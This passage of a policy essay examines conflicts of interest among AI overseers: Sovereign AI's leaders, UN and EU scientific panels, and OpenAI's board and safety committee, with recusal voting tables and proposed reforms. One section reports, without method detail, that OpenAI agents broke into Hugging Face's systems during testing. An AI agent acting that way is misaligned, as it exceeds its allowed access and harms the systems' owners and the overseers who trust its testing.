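| Recusal | She stays out of decisions that may touch a real or perceived conflict | The companies this covers |
| Approval | The permanent secretary agreed to the mitigations | The mitigations themselves |

The recruitment details address a charge of favoritism in hiring, but they do not help readers judge Ashman's conflicts in the job. The most likely conflict comes from her career in venture capital. Venture capitalists often keep a share of the profits of funds they helped run, sometimes for years after leaving. If Ashman has such a share and a company from one of those funds applies to Sovereign AI, she could gain from a public investment in it. Her recusal presumably covers this, but founders competing for the same money cannot tell which applications she stays out of.

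A member of Parliament had asked in May, without naming anyone, how the government was making sure that the appointment did not reflect personal or political connections, including any to "former senior political figures". The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the recruitment process and the general recusal in almost the same words that Sovereign AI used three months later. Neither his answer, *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), nor the declaration addresses whether any such connection existed.

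Narayan's answer gives more detail about who else decides. Ashman chairs an investment committee that can approve deals up to a set limit and reports every month to the board of a government-owned company. If she steps aside, her colleagues presumably decide. Some of Sovereign AI's other leaders come from the same industry, including its chair, James Wise, who is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. A recusal protects a decision only if the remaining members have no stake in it, so the other leaders' declarations matter as much as hers. The department could publish all of them in the form it used for Hogarth, listing each company and what the person has done about their tie to it.

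## The UN's scientific panel on AI

Suzanne Ashman's declaration of interests is public, though it leaves out much. Members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must also declare their interests, but the panel's first report, in July 2026, did not include their declarations. The panel's 40 experts summarize AI research for governments, so their influence depends on whether governments trust them.

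### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 members, weighing expertise, region and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

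More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Staff from all three now also work in the panel's secretariat. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people on Guterres's list for three years. The United States voted against and complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen them, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

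Ukraine abstained from the vote to appoint the panel because of the expert nominated by Russia. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine's representative says that the expert has close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and sees a potential conflict of interest. The expert, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, where he works on "human-centric AI", and chairs Russia's AI ethics commission. Sberbank also develops language models, and the panel's first report cites a company page about one of them.

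The concern was reasonable, but the Assembly voted on all 40 nominees together, so Ukraine could object to one only by declining to support them all. The resolution also has no procedure for removing a single member later.

### A duty to disclose

The resolution requires candidates to fully disclose every financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, both when they are nominated and while they serve. This requirement is broader than most rules for company directors or federally funded researchers because it mentions personal interests and sets no minimum amount.

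A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. In the next draft, governments made disclosure compulsory and removed those adjectives. That was probably a good trade, but a member who believes that a tie merely looks bad now has an argument for leaving it out. Members may see a grant from someone who invested in an AI company that way.

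The resolution does not state who reads the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must step aside. Tony Oweke explains these omissions in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The bloc wanted governments to help guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

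At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member governments decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. At the AI panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules. They know the field, but the rules will cover their own interests as well as their colleagues'. On the day the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement and to publish the procedures.

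Guterres told the panel's first meeting that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep its advice impartial, according to a United Nations press release. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) relied on other protections when it described its scientific independence in its preliminary report. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else. That promise helps members resist direct pressure, such as a minister's demands, but it does much less about a member employed by an AI company, who can usually tell what would suit the company without being instructed.

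The panel is better protected from influence by the UN itself. Its findings do not need UN approval, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The staff who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content.

### Donors without amounts

Guterres had to support the panel within existing resources, so the resolution encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily, with the contributions made public. The resolution does not bar AI developers from donating. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them.

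Tucker and colleagues objected in a July 2026 article that the report gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind. A government that lent a meeting room would look the same on the report's list of donors as one that paid half the costs. Four of the panel's 40 members are from the donors' countries, but that could easily be chance, since the selection rules favored a spread of nationalities.

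Tucker and colleagues stressed that the missing details were "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They objected that readers had no way to check. This objection seems right, and it applies to more than money. They pointed out that the report warns about developers assessing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They also found that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, without explaining how the panel had chosen its topics.

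The panel had a partial excuse for the gaps in its preliminary report, which it produced within three months of its first meeting. It also said that it did not aim to cover every opportunity and risk. But in a report written by consensus, a member's interests would be most likely to show in the choice of topics.

The critics want members' declarations to be published. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is linked to a particular piece of work. Finally, they want a firewall between the panel and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat and has its own policy agenda. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to give the office that role.

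The critics also have ties, which the article discloses in a few sentences at the end. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The panel could have published a similar note for each of its 40 members.

### Ties to the companies' investors

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation into the panel's independence. It reported that the "supposedly independent" panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

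That acknowledgement is less dramatic than it sounds, because the resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts rather than to have none, and so assumes that some will have them. The closeness of each tie and the panel's response to it matter more.

One tie of the kind Ahmed describes had been public for more than a year. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million in donations. The donors include Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* also lists the Future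 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, as a donor. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

The link between Bengio and Anthropic is fairly weak. A gift to LawZero gives him no stake in Anthropic, and it could bias him only if he expected Tallinn to reward a report favorable to Anthropic by giving more to LawZero. The patient groups whose representatives sat on FDA committees had a closer tie, because they took money directly from drug companies. Bengio's link would be stronger if Tallinn had supplied most of the $30 million. It also matters more because Bengio is a co-chair and helps set the panel's rules.

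Several other members have closer ties to AI companies. The table draws on the United Nations' *Panel Members*, a web page of short biographies, and on ties described earlier.

| Member | Public tie | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | Works for a frontier developer |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta | Works for a frontier developer |
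| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | Employer is one of OpenAI's largest investors |
| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist of Salesforce | Employer sells AI products |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank | Employer develops its own models and is state-owned |
| Jian Wang | Founded Alibaba Cloud; now directs Zhejiang Lab | Former company's group develops leading Chinese models |
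| Hoda Heidari | Teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, runs the machine learning department |
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-president of LawZero | A donor to LawZero invested in Anthropic |

Barral and Nickel have the most direct ties to frontier developers. In the study of FDA votes, the members who tended to favor a company were those with ties only to that company, and Barral and Nickel each work for one company. Their jobs are public, so readers can take them into account, but their biographies do not show whether they own shares in their employers, as senior staff at such companies often do.

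Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big US technology companies, and doubts that the panel can protect its experts from those companies' influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The resolution limits only how many members may come from the same organization, so in principle a majority of the panel could work for AI companies, provided they worked for different ones.

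There is a good case for having some company employees on the panel. Barral and Nickel know how developers train and test models, which outsiders often have to guess. The panel's 40 members work towards a broad consensus, so a few company employees cannot easily impose a conclusion, though they may be able to soften one.

### The brief on OpenAI

The panel's ties matter more when it writes about a single company. Its first thematic brief, dated 21 September 2026, examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to Oweke, such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

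Barral and Nickel work for OpenAI's competitors, and Tadesse works for one of its investors. An institutional review board would probably have let all three answer questions and then asked them to leave. Heidari's position is less clear. Kolter's committee oversees OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and a department head normally has some say in an assistant professor's career. This connection is closer than the one between the Stanford professors in *Oracle*, who had tenure. If Heidari worked on the brief, the other members should have known about the connection, but nothing suggests that it affected what the panel wrote.

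Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief was too easy on the company. They say the panel treated the attack mainly as a failure to align the model, when it was a failure of security and oversight by the people who built and tested it. They would have put more weight on legal liability. They also object to describing agents as if they had motives, and cite Bengio's use of "lying" on his blog as another example.

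The brief leaves some responsibility with OpenAI. It attributes agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. It also discusses civil liability, but notes that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI.

This criticism and the Byline Times story, taken together, do not support the conclusion that the companies' investors bought a gentler brief. Bengio has long been concerned about losing control of AI, which is a simpler explanation for the emphasis. LawZero's work may be a more relevant interest than its donors' shares, because a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI benefits when governments hear that current models are hard to control. Many safety researchers have the same interest, and excluding them all would leave the panel with few people able to analyze the incident.

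Eleven days after the Byline Times story appeared, Tucker and his co-authors also listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns. Any steps the UN had taken by then to address the conflicts it acknowledged had not satisfied them.

### The European Union's panel

The EU has a scientific panel with stricter rules on ties to industry. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 68 of the Act requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must also draw up a public declaration of interests. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must have procedures to manage and prevent conflicts.

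Under the EU's rules, the four members of the UN panel who work for big US technology companies would almost certainly be ineligible, and so would Neznamov. Román Orús, who co-founded the technology company Multiverse Computing, probably would be too. Bengio's case is harder, but he might well be eligible, because an investor in a provider is not itself a provider. His declaration could show Tallinn's gift if the form asked about the finances of an expert's organization as well as the expert's own.

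The EU has more reason than the UN to exclude company employees from its panel, because that panel is closer to enforcement. Its experts can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. Under the regulation, they can also ask the Commission to demand information from the company that makes the model (European Commission, 2025). A company's employee could use either power to cause trouble for a rival. The UN panel has no such powers, so including people from industry is less risky.

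That difference does not justify keeping the declarations private. The UN panel's only power is to persuade, and it has more members with company jobs to explain. It could publish the declarations without losing any of its experts' knowledge, although some members might object to naming a spouse or a friend. The panel could leave those names out and still publish the jobs, grants and shareholdings.

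The EU's panel has less freedom from the institution it advises. The Commission selects its experts, and under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) they can adopt only rules that the panel's secretariat has proposed and agreed to. Those rules must cover voting and apply the regulation's principles for experts, and the panel must review them at least every two years. The UN panel can write its own rules without outside approval, so it could require members to leave the discussion when a brief concerns their employer or one of its competitors.

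## The cases measured against the two sets of rules

Members of the UN panel must declare more than directors of a listed company do, but the public has seen less of their declarations. The other cases are just as uneven. The last three columns of the table give a judgment on whether the stock exchanges' tests, the Delaware courts and research ethics rules would have required more of the people involved than they did. Most of these rules did not bind them, and several answers are close calls. For the courts, "yes" means a judge would probably not have treated the person as disinterested.

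| Case | Tie | Who knew, and when | Remedy | Exchange tests | Delaware courts | Research ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, OpenAI director | Marriage to a woman who joined OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic | The public knew of the engagement from the start, but nobody updated the page | Resignation in 2021 | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Shivon Zilis, OpenAI director | Worked for Elon Musk and had children with him | The board knew of the job when she joined, and of the children's father from July 2022 | None published; resignation in 2023 | No | Yes, once the board knew | Yes |
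| Sam Altman, OpenAI chief executive | Stakes in suppliers | The old board in part; the new board, according to its chair; the public mostly through the press and a trial | Recusal from final approvals | No | Not for every deal | Yes |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI safety committee | Government job, former employers, an old friendship | The public, in September 2026, though the announcement left out Anthropic | Recusal in the government job | No | Probably not | Yes, in part |
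| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic trustee | A future job at Anthropic | The public, when Anthropic announced it; the dates of any talks are unpublished | Departure from the Trust | No | Perhaps | Yes, during any talks |
| David Sacks and Ian Hogarth, government advisers | Stakes in AI companies | The White House, then the public months later, for Sacks; the department, then the public through a register, for Hogarth | Partial sales and waivers for Sacks; sales and recusal for Hogarth | No | Yes for Sacks | Yes for Sacks |
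| UN panel members | Jobs at developers, grants from their investors | The UN, under its rules, but not readers of the first report | None published | No | Probably, for work on a competitor | Yes |

### The less obvious answers

The exchange tests would have changed little because they mostly concern jobs at the company and payments from it. Karnofsky may be an exception. If his wife's post as a vice president at OpenAI counted as an executive office, he would not have been independent until three years after she left. That would have been the right result for the wrong reason, because the test would have covered her old job but not her new company. Even then, he could have kept his seat and his vote, because the exchanges require only that most directors be independent.

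Only the least precise research ethics rule would have covered Zilis's relationship with Musk. The federal rule for health researchers would not have covered it because the two were not married. The Common Rule's ban on any conflicting interest is vague enough to include the relationship, provided someone knows about it.

Altman's first proposal on the fusion company Helion probably comes close to satisfying a Delaware court. As Local News Matters reported, Zilis testified that the board knew about Altman's and Greg Brockman's financial interests in Helion and that neither man voted on the deal. Her evidence is fairly credible because she was a witness for the side opposing Altman. She still thought the proposal came "super out of left field" and was a "major bet on a speculative technology". Abstaining from the vote does not address her unease about why the board was considering Helion at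 all. A review board would also have kept Altman out of the discussion, except to answer questions.

Hogarth is the only person in the table who did more than any of the three sets of rules would have required. The White House posted Sacks's AI waiver only after he had negotiated the chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, whereas the FDA must publish a committee member's financial waiver before the committee meets.

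For Christiano, the government side needs nothing more, and the gap is the missing recusal over METR in his work for OpenAI.

### Opposite presumptions

A Delaware court presumes that a director can judge a matter fairly, and the 2025 amendments strengthened that presumption for listed companies. On a review board, a member with a conflict leaves before the vote, without anyone having to show bias. The contrast has exceptions, since the stock exchanges also set thresholds in advance and the FDA grants waivers. But the exchanges use their thresholds to classify directors, while research rules use theirs to decide who must disclose an interest or stay out of a decision.

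Each tradition's presumption suits the people it protects. Shareholders usually elect the directors, can sell their shares, and can recover money if a conflicted board overpays for something. A patient in a drug trial has little say in who sits on the review board, and damages will not undo an injury. People whom a dangerous AI model might harm are in much the same position as the patient, since they did not choose the overseers and cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. So company law seems adequate for OpenAI's purchases of chips and electricity, where the likely harm is a bad price, while research ethics is the better guide for decisions to release or halt a model.

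Company law has the same gap. Delaware's safe harbors and the SEC's related-party rule both concern deals, and a decision to delay a model is not a deal. A director whose closest friend runs a competitor could vote for the delay without triggering either. The duty of loyalty would still apply, but to enforce it a shareholder would have to find out about the friendship and sue.

### What both sets of rules miss

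Suppose two members of a safety panel depend on grants from the same foundation, and the foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI developer. Applying the exchange tests would reveal no payment from the developer. The federal rule for health researchers would not require the members to disclose the donor's investments. A journal's disclosure form might list the grant, but readers would have to find out the rest themselves.

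Open Philanthropy's internal policy comes closer than any of these, because it also asks staff who investigate grants to list their "providers of financial support". The remedy depends partly on how intense the conflict is and partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available. Considering whether other reviewers are available is sensible in a small field, but it means a shortage of experts can excuse a serious conflict. A government would need a similar rule for grantees who advise it.

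Under the exchanges' rules, a director can be married to a competitor's president and pass every automatic test, as long as the two companies do little business with each other. The FDA, by contrast, considers interests in competitors when it screens its experts.

Thresholds also work poorly for fast-growing equity. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold, from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The White House cleared Sacks's remaining cryptocurrency partly because it was under 3.8 percent of his investments. A stake in Anthropic that made up 3.8 percent of someone's investments in December would have made up about 17 percent by June, if it grew in line with the valuation and the other investments kept the same value. The health researchers' rule on unlisted shares and Hogarth's fixed sale price both avoid this problem.

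### Experts with a vote and witnesses without one

In a small field, strict rules may leave overseers who know too little. Open Philanthropy made this argument about its grants, and Karnofsky made it about company staff who advise on safety standards. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, its chair, Bret Taylor, said that Christiano's "technical judgment" would strengthen the safety committee. Christiano similarly said he was joining to "help provide expertise and assistance in a critical moment".

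Their best argument is that a committee has to know what to ask. A member who has trained models may be more likely than a retired executive to notice that a test result is missing. Cooper and Golec's study of FDA committees supports this, since members' expertise fell when the law excluded people with conflicts.

The clearest version of the opposing view is the Common Rule, under which a review board member with a conflict may inform the board but not vote. Tucker and colleagues, who want recusal rules for the UN panel, do not think publishing interests is enough: "Transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it." The best argument for this side is that an expert with a good case should be able to persuade colleagues who have no stake, and an expert who cannot persuade them should not be able to change the outcome by voting.

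The FDA evidence is weaker against this proposal than it first seems, because that law kept experts off the committees altogether and the study did not test what happens when they attend without voting. At OpenAI, Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, already observe board meetings without voting. But a non-voting expert can still steer a committee that understands too little to argue back, and members may find it awkward to reject the advice, as in Sah's experiments.

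How much a conflicted expert's vote matters therefore depends on the other members. If at least one member without ties can follow the technical argument, the committee loses little by hearing the expert as a witness instead of giving them a vote. If none can, the committee needs its own staff more than it needs the expert's vote. OpenAI's Foundation seems not to have such staff. Not For Private Gain quotes Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

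Overseers also cannot apply their expertise to events they are not told about. According to Local News Matters, Helen Toner testified that OpenAI's board learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review risky models. Rules about conflicts of interest would not have fixed this lack of information.

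### The privacy objection

A register that lists relationships exposes people who never agreed to oversee anything, such as Zilis's children. Open Philanthropy relied on this objection in 2017, and it has since gained legal support in Europe.

Lithuania required people in public service, and the heads of bodies that received public money, to declare their private interests, and put the declarations online. According to Stevens & Bolton's *The CJEU*, the declarations included details of spouses, partners and close relatives. One of these heads, known as OT, filed no declaration and argued that publication would harm his private life. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled for him in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the court found that the law did not properly balance the fight against corruption with the rights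 of the people named. The court also treated information about a spouse or cohabitant as data that can indirectly reveal sensitive facts. For example, a partner's name may show someone's sexual orientation.

The ruling concerned publishing the declarations online. It does not prevent an ethics office from asking for them, and American boards are mostly outside its reach. It suggests, though, that a European register should name people sparingly. A body could publish "recused because of a family relationship" without saying whose relationship it is. In a field this small, readers would sometimes guess correctly, and a wrong guess could hurt someone with no connection to the case. That risk seems tolerable for an overseer who votes on releasing frontier models, but probably too high for a junior analyst.

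### Two recusals on a committee of five

OpenAI's safety committee had four members according to Fortune (2025), so Christiano would be the fifth if none of them has left. Its votes have mattered more since September 2024, when it gained the power to delay a launch. Before that, it could only make recommendations, according to Fortune (2024).

Suppose two members of a five-member committee recuse themselves from deciding whether to halt a release, one because their company buys the model and the other because of a shareholding. If the committee's rules require a majority of all its members, halting the release takes three votes, so the remaining three must all agree. The recusals then have the same effect as votes against halting. If the rules require only a majority of those voting, two votes are enough to halt it.

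Suppose each member votes independently, with a 70 percent chance of voting to halt a dangerous model and a 20 percent chance of voting to halt a safe one. With three voters, the chance that all of them vote to halt a dangerous model is 0.7³, or 34 percent. The chance that at least two do is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78 percent. The same method gives the other rows.

| Arrangement | Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of halting a safe model |
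|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, no recusals | 3 of 5 | 84% | 6% |
| Two recused, majority of all members | 3 of 3 | 34% | 1% |
| Two recused, majority of those voting | 2 of 3 | 78% | 10% |
| Two recused and replaced by alternates | 3 of 5 | 84% | 6% |
| Seven members, two recused, majority of all members | 4 of 5 | 53% | 1% |
| Seven members, two recused, majority of those voting | 3 of 5 | 84% | 6% |
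| Five members, two recused, release needs three votes in favor | 1 of 3 | 97% | 49% |

Recusal can do more harm than the conflict. Suppose the two members stay, and their interests cut each one's chance of voting to halt a dangerous model from 70 to 50 percent. The committee would then halt it 72 percent of the time. Recusing them raises that chance only if the committee decides by a majority of those voting. If it still needs three votes, the chance falls by more than half. Real members read the same reports and influence each other, so the true differences are probably smaller, but they should run in the same direction.

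The last row shows how much the default matters. When a release needs the committee's consent, an absence counts against the release, and a single doubter can stop it. In the example, this rule catches nearly every dangerous model but also blocks almost half of the safe ones. The OpenAI committee's "effective approval right" could work either way, and outsiders cannot tell which row applies because its detailed terms are unpublished.

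Alternates restore the original odds only if they have no conflicts themselves. At OpenAI they would presumably come from the Foundation's six other directors, all of whom also sit on the company's board. Five of the six, including Altman, are on Not For Private Gain's list of directors with commercial ties. The exception is Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation. A larger committee drawn from the same board would have the same problem, so OpenAI would have to recruit from outside it. Counting only the votes of those present would require no new members, though a sensible rule would also set a minimum number of voters.

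### Reforms and their costs

The easiest reform is probably a recusal log. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to describe in its annual public report any occasions when directors' duties to the two boards conflicted, and what the boards decided. A good log would also record when in the process a person stepped aside. Altman's recusals at Helion left him free to propose the deal, and an entry reading only "recused" would not show that. Companies would object that an entry can reveal confidential talks with a supplier, but delaying publication by six months or a year would address most of that concern.

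Public registers work well for jobs, shares and grants, which the press and competitors can check. Hogarth's register shows that a government department can publish one without much trouble. Registers go out of date quickly, as Open Philanthropy's page on its OpenAI grant did, so they need updating every year and whenever something important changes. Some good candidates will refuse to list their investments, but that loss seems worth accepting for a body with power over frontier models. Members should disclose friendships and family relationships to a confidential reviewer rather than in a public register.

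That reviewer should come from outside, since friends of Zilis argued for keeping her on OpenAI's board. An outside conflicts officer could read the declarations and decide who must step aside. This costs money and slows urgent decisions, and a reviewer whom the chief executive can dismiss is no better than a friendly board. Directors without such ties should therefore choose the officer, or at OpenAI perhaps a state attorney general could approve the choice. The officer would still depend on people telling the truth, but a false answer would leave a record, as James Craigie's silence at Church & Dwight left a misleading statement to shareholders.

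Cooling-off periods would address the moves that registers and recusals address too late. A year's wait before a trustee or official joins a company they oversaw would have delayed Cuéllar's new job. If the rule also covered advisers, it would have prevented Christiano from holding his two roles at once, but a committee that badly needed him would have had to go a year without him. A year is a long time in this industry, and people with rare skills can earn a great deal elsewhere, so some employers might have to pay them to wait. A reasonable compromise would be a shorter wait for people moving into oversight roles than for people moving into a company's management, because only the second group joins the side they used to check.

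OpenAI's Foundation would be more independent of the company it controls if more of its directors served only on its board. Two of its eleven directors do now. For them to become a majority, four of the nine directors who serve on both boards would have to leave the company's board, or the Foundation would have to recruit eight more people. Foundation directors would then know less about the company, but observer seats like Kolter's and Christiano's can reduce this problem. Starting with the three shared directors on the safety committee would achieve the most with the least disruption.

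Fan and Nguyen go further and propose changing company law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. This would extend one of OpenAI's safeguards to competitors that lack it, but it might not cover larger companies such as Google and Meta, which are not startups. Several more committees would also have to recruit from the same small pool of people. Unless the law defined independence in a way that covers competitors, shared funders and personal ties, a company could comply by appointing the chief executive's friends.
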